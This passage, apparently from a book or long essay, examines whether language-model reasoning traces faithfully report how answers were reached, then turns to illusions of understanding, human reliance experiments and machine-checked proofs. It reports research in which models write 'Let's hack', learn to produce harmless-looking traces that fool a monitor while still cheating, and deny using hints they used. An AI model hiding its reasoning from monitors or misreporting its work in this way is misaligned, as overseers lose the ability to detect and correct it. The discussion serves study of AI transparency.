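Letting the patient decide might help in some cases. A doctor could tell her that he would choose treatment X, and explain why, but that an algorithm with a better record than most clinicians recommends treatment Y for reasons nobody knows. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that this has limits, since an unconscious patient can't choose and it makes no sense to ask two patients which of them should be treated first. Patients may also be particularly poorly placed to judge a new technology. A patient who can't assess the algorithm's record has to rely on the doctor's account of it, and the doctor may have no source except the developers' leaflet.

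## Whether reasoning traces report how a model reached its answer

Many language models write out steps in ordinary words before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it looks more like an explanation than LIME's coloured patches do.

Suppose the doctor pastes a patient's notes into a language model and asks what dose of a drug to prescribe. The notes include a colleague's comment, "I'd try 50 mg". The reasoning in the trace is roughly that the usual dose is 100 mg, the kidneys clear this drug, and this patient's kidneys work at half the normal rate, so the dose should be halved. The model's answer is 50 mg.

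The doctor could treat the trace as testimony about what led the model to 50 mg. Used this way, the trace justifies a belief only if it is faithful. If the model took the dose from the colleague's note and would have given it regardless of the patient's kidney function, the testimony is false.

She could also treat the trace as an argument, by looking up how the body clears the drug, reading the patient's blood test and checking whether they support giving half the dose. The argument's quality depends on its premises and logic, whatever caused the model to write it.

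If a clinician checks every step of a model's reasoning for a 50 mg dose, it makes no difference to whether she should believe the dose is right if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters when she doesn't check every step. She might treat the model's answer as independent support for her colleague's, which would be a mistake if the model copied the dose from the colleague's note. Faithfulness also matters for the next patient, because a model that copies doses from notes will copy the wrong ones too.

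In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer and leave out no relevant cause. It seems better to keep soundness separate, because a trace that read "the note recommends 50 mg, so 50 mg" could accurately report a poor reason. Their worry that researchers treat traces as explanations is still fair. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

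### How training shapes a trace

At first, people got traces by asking a model to think step by step, which often improved its answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that traces written on request are under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of a model's output. By contrast, developers train reasoning models by having them write a long trace for each of many problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct final answers. In the basic version, nobody grades the steps.

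The trace then works like rough notes. Training doesn't reward the model for making the notes look respectable, and researchers have found traces in which models openly state that they will cheat, with phrases like "Let's hack". Training doesn't reward a complete or accurate record either, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, expect future models to keep making leaps of logic without acknowledging them in their traces, unless developers change the training.

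Rewarding a model for how its traces look can make them less reliable as reports of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Baker and colleagues included a monitor's assessment of the trace in the reward, and the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating. Korbak and colleagues think weaker pressure might have a similar effect. For example, rewarding final answers that people like may also change the traces, because the same parameters produce both.

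Many products show users a summary of the trace, or only the answer. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation about showing the raw trace, since doing so might put companies under pressure to train traces to look safe. A summary avoids some of that pressure, but readers must then trust that the summary matches the trace, and also that the trace matches whatever produced the answer.

### Planting a hint

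To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know what produced the answer. Usually nobody does, so they introduce a cause themselves. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with the options reordered so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. The models then often picked B even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options but gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

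Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace acknowledged it about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. It went through these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
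2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the trace openly depends on the hint.

The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times, and the judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Traces acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when the answer came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

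These numbers are less reliable than they look. A model could switch to the hinted option by chance, and the test would then count an accurate trace as unfaithful. The rate also depends on the judge. For the professor hint, a method that started by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3%, while the stricter judge gave 53.9%. Presumably many traces mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the model's own work. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in one by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes most of the gap with Chen's figure to his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

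The rate at which traces acknowledge hints that swayed the answer determines how much a reader can learn from a trace that doesn't mention one. Suppose a hint sways 20 of every 100 answers, about the lowest average among Young's models. If traces acknowledge the hint in a quarter of those 20 cases, 95 traces don't mention it, 15 for swayed answers and 80 for answers the hint didn't affect. So if a trace doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint swayed the answer is 15 in 95, or about 16%, barely lower than the initial 20%. If traces acknowledge the hint in 90% of the swayed cases, the chance falls to 2 in 82, or about 2%.

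A reader who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the hint acknowledged. Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Unfaithful traces without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces in response to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

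When asked whether a place in the northern hemisphere is south of one in the southern hemisphere, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. One trace contained the argument that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. By that reasoning, the answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model answered no 126 times out of 200. One of those traces contained the argument that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but no single rule could have produced both.

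A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of the two questions, its answers to that kind of question leaned towards yes or no, and the lean explained the mistakes. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates can't be compared with those from the hint tests, because Claude's 0.04% is a share of all pairs, whether or not a lean affected the answers, while its 25% in Chen and colleagues' test is a share of the answers that a hint had changed.

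Reversing a question might also make a model recall different facts, and the trace could then be a faithful report of a confused memory. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in 18% of unfaithful pairs (the median across models), the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. They also found signs of a lean toward one answer inside a model before it had written any reasoning. These findings are decent evidence of unfaithful reasoning in some cases. But in about half of the pairs only the facts changed, which makes confused memory harder to rule out.

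*Would this change your answer?* (2026) collects many more examples by running counterfactual experiments, which test whether changing a model's input changes its choice. Some of the traces give a wrong reason, such as one that attributed a choice to the fame of the television show *Phineas and Ferb*. Others contain nothing false but leave out so much that nobody could have used them to predict what the model did.

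### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model for what caused its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of parts that often correspond to ideas people can name. They then traced which parts affected which as the model responded to a prompt. When it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, parts associated with Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the original model's activity for Texas and added activity for California. It then answered Sacramento, which showed that the model had worked out an intermediate step without writing it down.

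Barez and colleagues describe what Lindsey's team found when the model added 36 and 59. One path through the model worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that did more of the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method does give 95, so the explanation is a good argument for the answer, but as far as anyone can tell it is false testimony about how the model reached it.

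The example is limited because the model gave its account in reply to a later question, which makes it a post-hoc explanation and not a trace written while reaching the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model did. Traces may also compare quite well with interpretability tools. In an experiment on a small reasoning model, *Would this change your answer?* found that these tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

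Later work at Anthropic may explain why a model's accounts of itself leave so much out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model can report and deliberately reason with a privileged part of its internal activity, but not with most of its processing. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that they identified this part by measuring how strongly each piece of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the work from the perspective of neuroscience, where the idea of a global workspace originated. They exchanged questions with a member of the team while writing, and the team changed the paper partly in response, so their commentary isn't a fully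 independent check. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, a trace could include everything the model can put into words and still omit most of what produced the answer.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

The hint test counts a trace as unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may only be incomplete, since any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They ran the hint test on three fairly small models, and it classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. When they replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the traces had been helping to produce those answers.

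They also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 traces, which they take as a sign that its traces were incomplete and not unfaithful. But this is compatible with a low rate for each trace. If every trace has the same chance *q* of mentioning the hint, then

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁶ = 0.9,

which gives a *q* of about 13%. The doctor reads one trace, not sixteen. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

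Their best point is that a hint can affect a model's answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. In the doctor's case, the colleague's "50 mg" might have led the model to look for a reason to halve the dose. The model would then have written the steps about the kidneys, and those steps would have led to its answer. The trace would correctly report one cause of the answer but omit an earlier one.

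The omission doesn't matter if the doctor only wants to know whether the model took the kidneys into account, because it did. But if she wants to know whether the model is a second opinion, independent of her colleague, the incomplete trace misleads her as badly as an invented one would. Some traces also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while demonstrably using them. Those traces are unfaithful on any definition.

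### When the model needs its trace

Korbak and colleagues write that a model might write its reasoning down either because it cannot solve the problem otherwise or merely because it tends to.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that can make the trace necessary for reaching an answer. To choose each word, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result that appears near the top can't go back to a lower layer unless the model writes it down and reads it at the bottom when choosing the next word. A calculation with too many successive steps for one trip up the stack therefore has to pass through the written text.

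A model that can't multiply 347 by 89 in one go might write that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and 347 × 9 is 3,123, then add them to get 30,883. A researcher can change 27,760 to 27,860 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 30,983, it was using the number in the trace. If it still answers 30,883, that step made no difference. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests on Claude models and found that the effect of the trace on the answer varied a lot between tasks. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model gave 12 as the square root of 144 even after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

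A trace is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have answered without it, because at least some of its steps must have helped to produce the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws on earlier work to reach the same conclusion, that a model has to reveal its reasoning when a task is hard enough.

The hint tests mostly study cases where the model can answer without a long calculation, since it can read "the answer is C" and answer C. A rate of 25% is therefore a poor guide to whether a trace is faithful on a problem with forty dependent steps. It may be a better guide to the doctor's question, because copying 50 mg from a note is just as easy.

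A trace can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. Extra text can therefore help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever the words mean. A trace can also include the arithmetic but omit the reason for choosing that calculation. Korbak and colleagues accept that other relevant reasoning may not appear, and that a model could in principle use words in ways people can't decode. But they think current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human text.

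Models could also need written traces for fewer problems as they become able to do more within a single pass, and some experimental designs reason without words at all. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had found in its own tests that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

### Evidence for developers and for users

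Barez and Korbak disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate, but not to treat them as explanations without further checks. Korbak and colleagues concede that chains of thought are incomplete but still want developers to monitor them.

Much of the difference comes from who is reading the trace. Korbak and colleagues consider a developer searching for signs of misbehaviour across many tasks. If a monitor catches a third of the cases that other checks miss, it is worth having, provided nobody takes a clean trace as proof of safety. Barez and colleagues consider a doctor or lawyer who reads one trace to decide whether to believe one answer. A trace that would have looked the same whatever caused the answer is of little use to that reader as testimony.

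A doctor can still use a reasoning trace as an argument for a diagnosis, even if it doesn't report how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues consider this reply. They imagine a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine, which the doctor can use to verify the diagnosis. They answer that this could hide systematic biases, which is true. If the model always suggests the more common of two diseases and can find textbook support for either, each argument might pass her check without her noticing the pattern. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes scoring traces for legibility, which is roughly whether a reader can follow them, and coverage, which is whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both measures are better suited to judging a trace as an argument than as testimony,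 since the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would do well on both even if the model added the numbers another way.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. By the likelihood test for explanations, if a reader loses confidence when she finds a flaw in a trace, she should gain some when she checks carefully and finds none. The size of the gain depends on whether she could have spotted a flaw, which is sometimes possible in mathematics.

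One test problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. In its trace, the model tried a single set of values for *n* = 2, which gave 14 on one side and 16 on the other. It then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards.

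A reader can see, without knowing anything about the model, that one failed attempt can't do that. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid. The answer could still be right, but the trace gives the reader no reason to believe it, so she has only the model's record on similar problems to go on. If the trace had contained a complete proof, she could have checked it line by line or with a program, and wouldn't have needed the record.

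A doctor reading a model's reasoning trace for a drug dose can see that half of 100 is 50, but not whether the kidneys clear the drug. For that, she has to look in a reference book or rely on how often the model is right about such things.

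## Explanations and the feeling of understanding

The doctor may feel that she understands the dose before she opens a reference book. The trace mentions kidneys, the arithmetic is simple, and 50 mg now seems obvious. If she would have had the same feeling about a wrong dose, the feeling gives her no more reason to believe this one is right.

### How people misjudge what they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate how well they understand the workings of ordinary things. They named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

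1. Participants learned a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the mechanisms of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

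Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general boastfulness doesn't account for it. Later studies found the same illusion of understanding in children and in experts.

A lower rating after a difficult task could also reflect discouragement. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson avoided this problem by testing people's understanding directly. NPR Illinois (2015) describes her studies of bicycles. Over a quarter of participants chose a wrong design in one study, and 43% did in another. One of the wrong designs had the chain looped around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

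One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, the doctor knows how to photograph a mole and what the green patch on the screen stands for, and this may feel to her like knowing how the model classifies moles.

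*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, because they assume that following the explanation at one level means they understand the underlying mechanism.

The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks scientists have the same weakness. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he argues that the feeling of understanding is a kind of confidence, strengthened by hindsight. Before Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their estimates as closer to what they believed had happened than they really were. A doctor who reads a model's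 reasons after seeing its answer is in a similar position. She may think she would have chosen 50 mg anyway, but she might have thought the same of 75 mg if the model had recommended that.

Trout also cites research on overconfidence. In one experiment, people chose the most common cause of death in the United States and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, or odds of less than 3 to 1. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or higher, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

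Trout concludes that the sense of understanding isn't even associated with accurate explanation. The confidence data support a milder conclusion, because people were right more often when they were surer. Their confidence was evidence that they were right, but much weaker evidence than they took it to be. *Making Sense of Understanding* (2022) replies to Trout that understanding does matter to knowledge, and defends a pragmatic account of understanding. That could be true even if the *feeling* of understanding is a poor sign that someone understands.

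### Clarity as a signal to stop

The feeling of understanding can also lead people to stop thinking about a question. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, argues that people use a sense of clarity as a "thought-terminating heuristic". Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a rough way to tell when they have thought enough about something. They keep going while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear.

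This makes people easy to mislead. Someone who wants others to accept a false system of ideas only has to make it feel clear for long enough that they stop examining it before they find its flaws. Dishonest people also have an advantage over honest ones, because they can choose whatever account feels clearest, whether or not it is accurate. One of Nguyen's examples is conspiracy theories, which make it easy to explain almost anything, including why outsiders disagree. His other example is the single score that ranks countries by quality of life, which administrators may adopt for good reasons, so a misleading sense of clarity doesn't require bad intentions.

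Language models could produce a feeling of understanding by accident. Developers often train them on people's preferences, and people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations. Training can therefore reward explanations that satisfy users, whether or not they help users notice mistakes.

Relying on clarity can be reasonable. Nguyen describes work by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that trusting ideas that are easy to process works well when most of the ideas a person meets are true. A doctor whose model is usually right is in that position. But the same rule would lead her to accept the model's mistakes when they are clearly explained. She would also have little chance to correct the rule, because she may never hear about a melanoma she missed, whereas an engineer with a bad theory of bridges finds out when they collapse.

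Nguyen presents his view as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. A preregistered experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, provides some support. Each of 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

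After each question, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied. When Theta's answer was right, 71.4% wrote a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, and 28.2% did if it came with one. The explanation may have told them what they would have asked, which is harmless if the answer is right. But explanations also reduced the rate of follow-up questions from 65.3% to 27.6% when the answer was wrong. Participants saw less need to ask more, and they weren't hurrying, since explanations had no significant effect on how long they spent on a question.

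### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Researchers can test whether an explanation gives people better justified beliefs or only stronger ones by comparing how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. The difference between the two rates is a simple measure of discrimination, meaning the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose doctors accept 80% of the skin model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After the hospital adds the coloured patch, they accept 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The gap is still 40 percentage points, so the doctors trust the model more but are no better at telling when it is wrong. If they had instead accepted 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the gap would have grown to 70 points, and the patch would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

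Counting correct decisions can hide this. When 950 of 1,000 answers are right, the patch raises the doctors' correct decisions from 790 (760 right answers accepted and 30 wrong ones rejected) to 880 (855 and 25). But they would have made 950 correct decisions by accepting everything. If the model were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would leave the total at 700, and with a worse model the total would fall. The improvement comes only from trusting a good model more, and a sentence on the screen about its success rate might have done the same.

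This matters particularly to a reliabilist because the process that produces the doctor's belief includes the doctor. Before the patch, 760 of the 780 answers she accepted were right (97.4%). With the patch, 855 of 880 were right (97.2%). She believes more answers, but they are no more likely to be true.

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't replace this measure. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in a language model's answer about research papers to its evidence. Participants reported significantly less trust in the model when they used the interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly.

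### What explanations did in experiments

Concern about empty explanations is older than modern AI. In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let a stranger use a photocopier first if she added that she had to make copies, which gave no reason for her to go first. This worked only when the favour was small. Malin Eiband and colleagues later tested such "placebic" explanations for an algorithm's advice and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones.

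In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when shown predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues extends this work to language models. These are the shares of participants who gave the same answer as Theta:

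| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap probably starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people would have guessed. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the narrower gap may be due to chance. Sources significantly improved discrimination, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

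*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied confidence instead of agreement. Its 301 participants read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study measured discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information about mistakes that the models' internal confidence contained.

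Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The models are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o), but the finding is about how people read, so it may well hold for newer models.

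When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, though, their own final answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

### Readers of reasoning traces

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice faults in step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single kind of error in the rest. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make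 similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

We can use these rates to calculate how much a reader learns when she finds nothing wrong. Suppose she thinks a trace is equally likely to be sound or to lack an important step. If she reads it and sees no error, the chance of a missing step falls only from 50% to about 42% (60.6 / (60.6 + 84.5)). If the possible flaw is instead a contradiction, the chance falls from 50% to about 27%. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

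The drug-dose trace could contain this kind of error. If the patient takes a second drug that slows the body's removal of the first, and the trace omits it, every line the doctor reads could still be correct.

A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but had almost no effect on their agreement or trust. Trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Park and colleagues read this as a sign that people trust reasoning when they like its conclusion. This is likely but not certain, since participants rated both at nearly the same time and may have wanted to be consistent.

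The test was hard because moral scenarios have no answer key, so readers had little to check the reasoning against. Park and colleagues call them a worst case. But the researchers made the test easier by asking directly about errors, which people reading a chatbot's answer at work would not usually be thinking about. The reasoning was also a tidy text that the researchers had a model write for the experiment, not the rough notes of a reasoning model.

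### When explanations help people catch errors

Some explanations do expose mistakes. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed students that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow, most of those who had trusted it stopped. The students didn't need to know how the classifier worked, because anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. The skin model's patch could also expose a mistake if it covered a hair or a ruler at the edge of the photograph. If it covers the mole's border, the doctor has to know which kinds of border matter to spot a mistake.

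Kim and colleagues also found that participants relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was strong evidence of a mistake. But the contradictions appeared in only three questions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the lower reliance.

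Sources let people compare an explanation with something outside it. When participants had links, they clicked on one only about a quarter of the time, yet 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the linked pages disagreed with it. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources made participants spend about half a minute longer on the question. Theta's sources were real and relevant, but those of other systems may not be. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes experiments in which citations increased trust even though they only weakly supported a claim.

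People also need enough knowledge to use what they find. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A dermatologist who overruled the skin model after seeing a strange patch would probably do better.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* mentions evidence that an explanation's value depends on how much work it takes to check, and that interfaces which force people to think before accepting an answer may reduce overreliance but require more effort. Time pressure may be one reason why *PaperTrail*'s users didn't change their reliance on a model they had come to trust less. An explanation that takes an hour to check may likewise be no use to a doctor who has ten minutes per patient.

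### Illusions of understanding in research

In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon well may think she understands it when she can only predict it, an error they connect with the illusion of explanatory depth. She may also think she is exploring every promising hypothesis when she is exploring only those that AI tools can test, and she may treat the tool as neutral, although it reflects its data and its makers. If a whole field adopts the same tools, few people are left to notice what those tools miss.

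The psychological part of this argument has some independent support. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. But scientists probably overrated their understanding long before they had AI, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that we should take this possibility seriously.

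This also suggests a reply to Messeri and Crockett. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, allows that scientists' understanding may not be so different from the coarse, patchy understanding of laypeople. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. On this view, a biologist who relies on a model she can't explain is doing what she has always done with her colleagues' work. The comparison is weaker if nobody understands the model, which was Koskinen's complaint about opaque systems.

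Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, starts instead from the claim that every scientific explanation is incomplete. An incomplete explanation therefore doesn't indicate an illusion, as long as scientists treat their explanations as provisional and keep trying to refute them. He recommends preregistration and formal modelling, which means stating a theory precisely enough to work out its implications. Both should help against the biases that Trout described. A scientist who wrote down her prediction before consulting the AI model can't later persuade herself that she knew the answer all along.

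A reliabilist could add that an illusion of understanding doesn't make a scientist's other beliefs unjustified. She may be wrong to think she knows why a protein folds as it does, and still be justified in believing it has the shape that a well-tested model predicts. The harm comes when she relies on her supposed understanding, for instance by assuming that the model will also work for a kind of protein it hasn't been tested on. A preregistered experiment would reveal the mistake, but if Nguyen is right, she is less likely to run one when the answer already seems clear.

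## Checking the answer instead of trusting the system

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on how clear it seems to them. The check works even if nobody understands the proof and its source is usually wrong. A dispute about colouring maps made the need for such a check obvious.

### A proof nobody could read through

Any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed, largely by hand, that the smallest such map must contain at least one of more than 1,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them. If it did, one could shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours and extend that colouring to the original, which contradicts the assumption that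 the original needs five.

Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check their proof of the four-color theorem without a computer. *Proofs Versus Experiments* connects some of the early criticism with the proof's lack of structure and elegance. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made a deeper criticism, arguing that mathematicians who accept the theorem have changed their idea of proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof and see for herself that it worked. Now she believed part of it on evidence that a machine worked, as she might believe the result of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that citing a computer has the same form, although the evidence for trusting computers is better.

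The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that proofs had always depended on this kind of evidence, since anyone who uses a long calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes. Burge later held that the computer's report is enough.

Teller's distinction seems right, but it doesn't give a mathematician a reason to believe a result that she can't survey. Tymoczko and the reliabilist both find that reason in evidence that the machine works. Mathematicians have since made that evidence much stronger. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, which still needed a computer. In 2008 Georges Gonthier described a version that a proof assistant had checked from beginning to end.

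### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for a computer to apply. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean. Suppose someone wants to be certain that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers:

1. She writes the statement in Lean's language, where it has exactly one meaning.
2. A person, a search program or a language model writes a proof in the same language.
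3. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of very basic steps.
4. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, compares each step with a fixed set of rules. If a single step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing the influence of expertise and persuasion. That matters if people tend to stop thinking when an argument feels clear, because fluency doesn't help a wrong proof pass the kernel's check.

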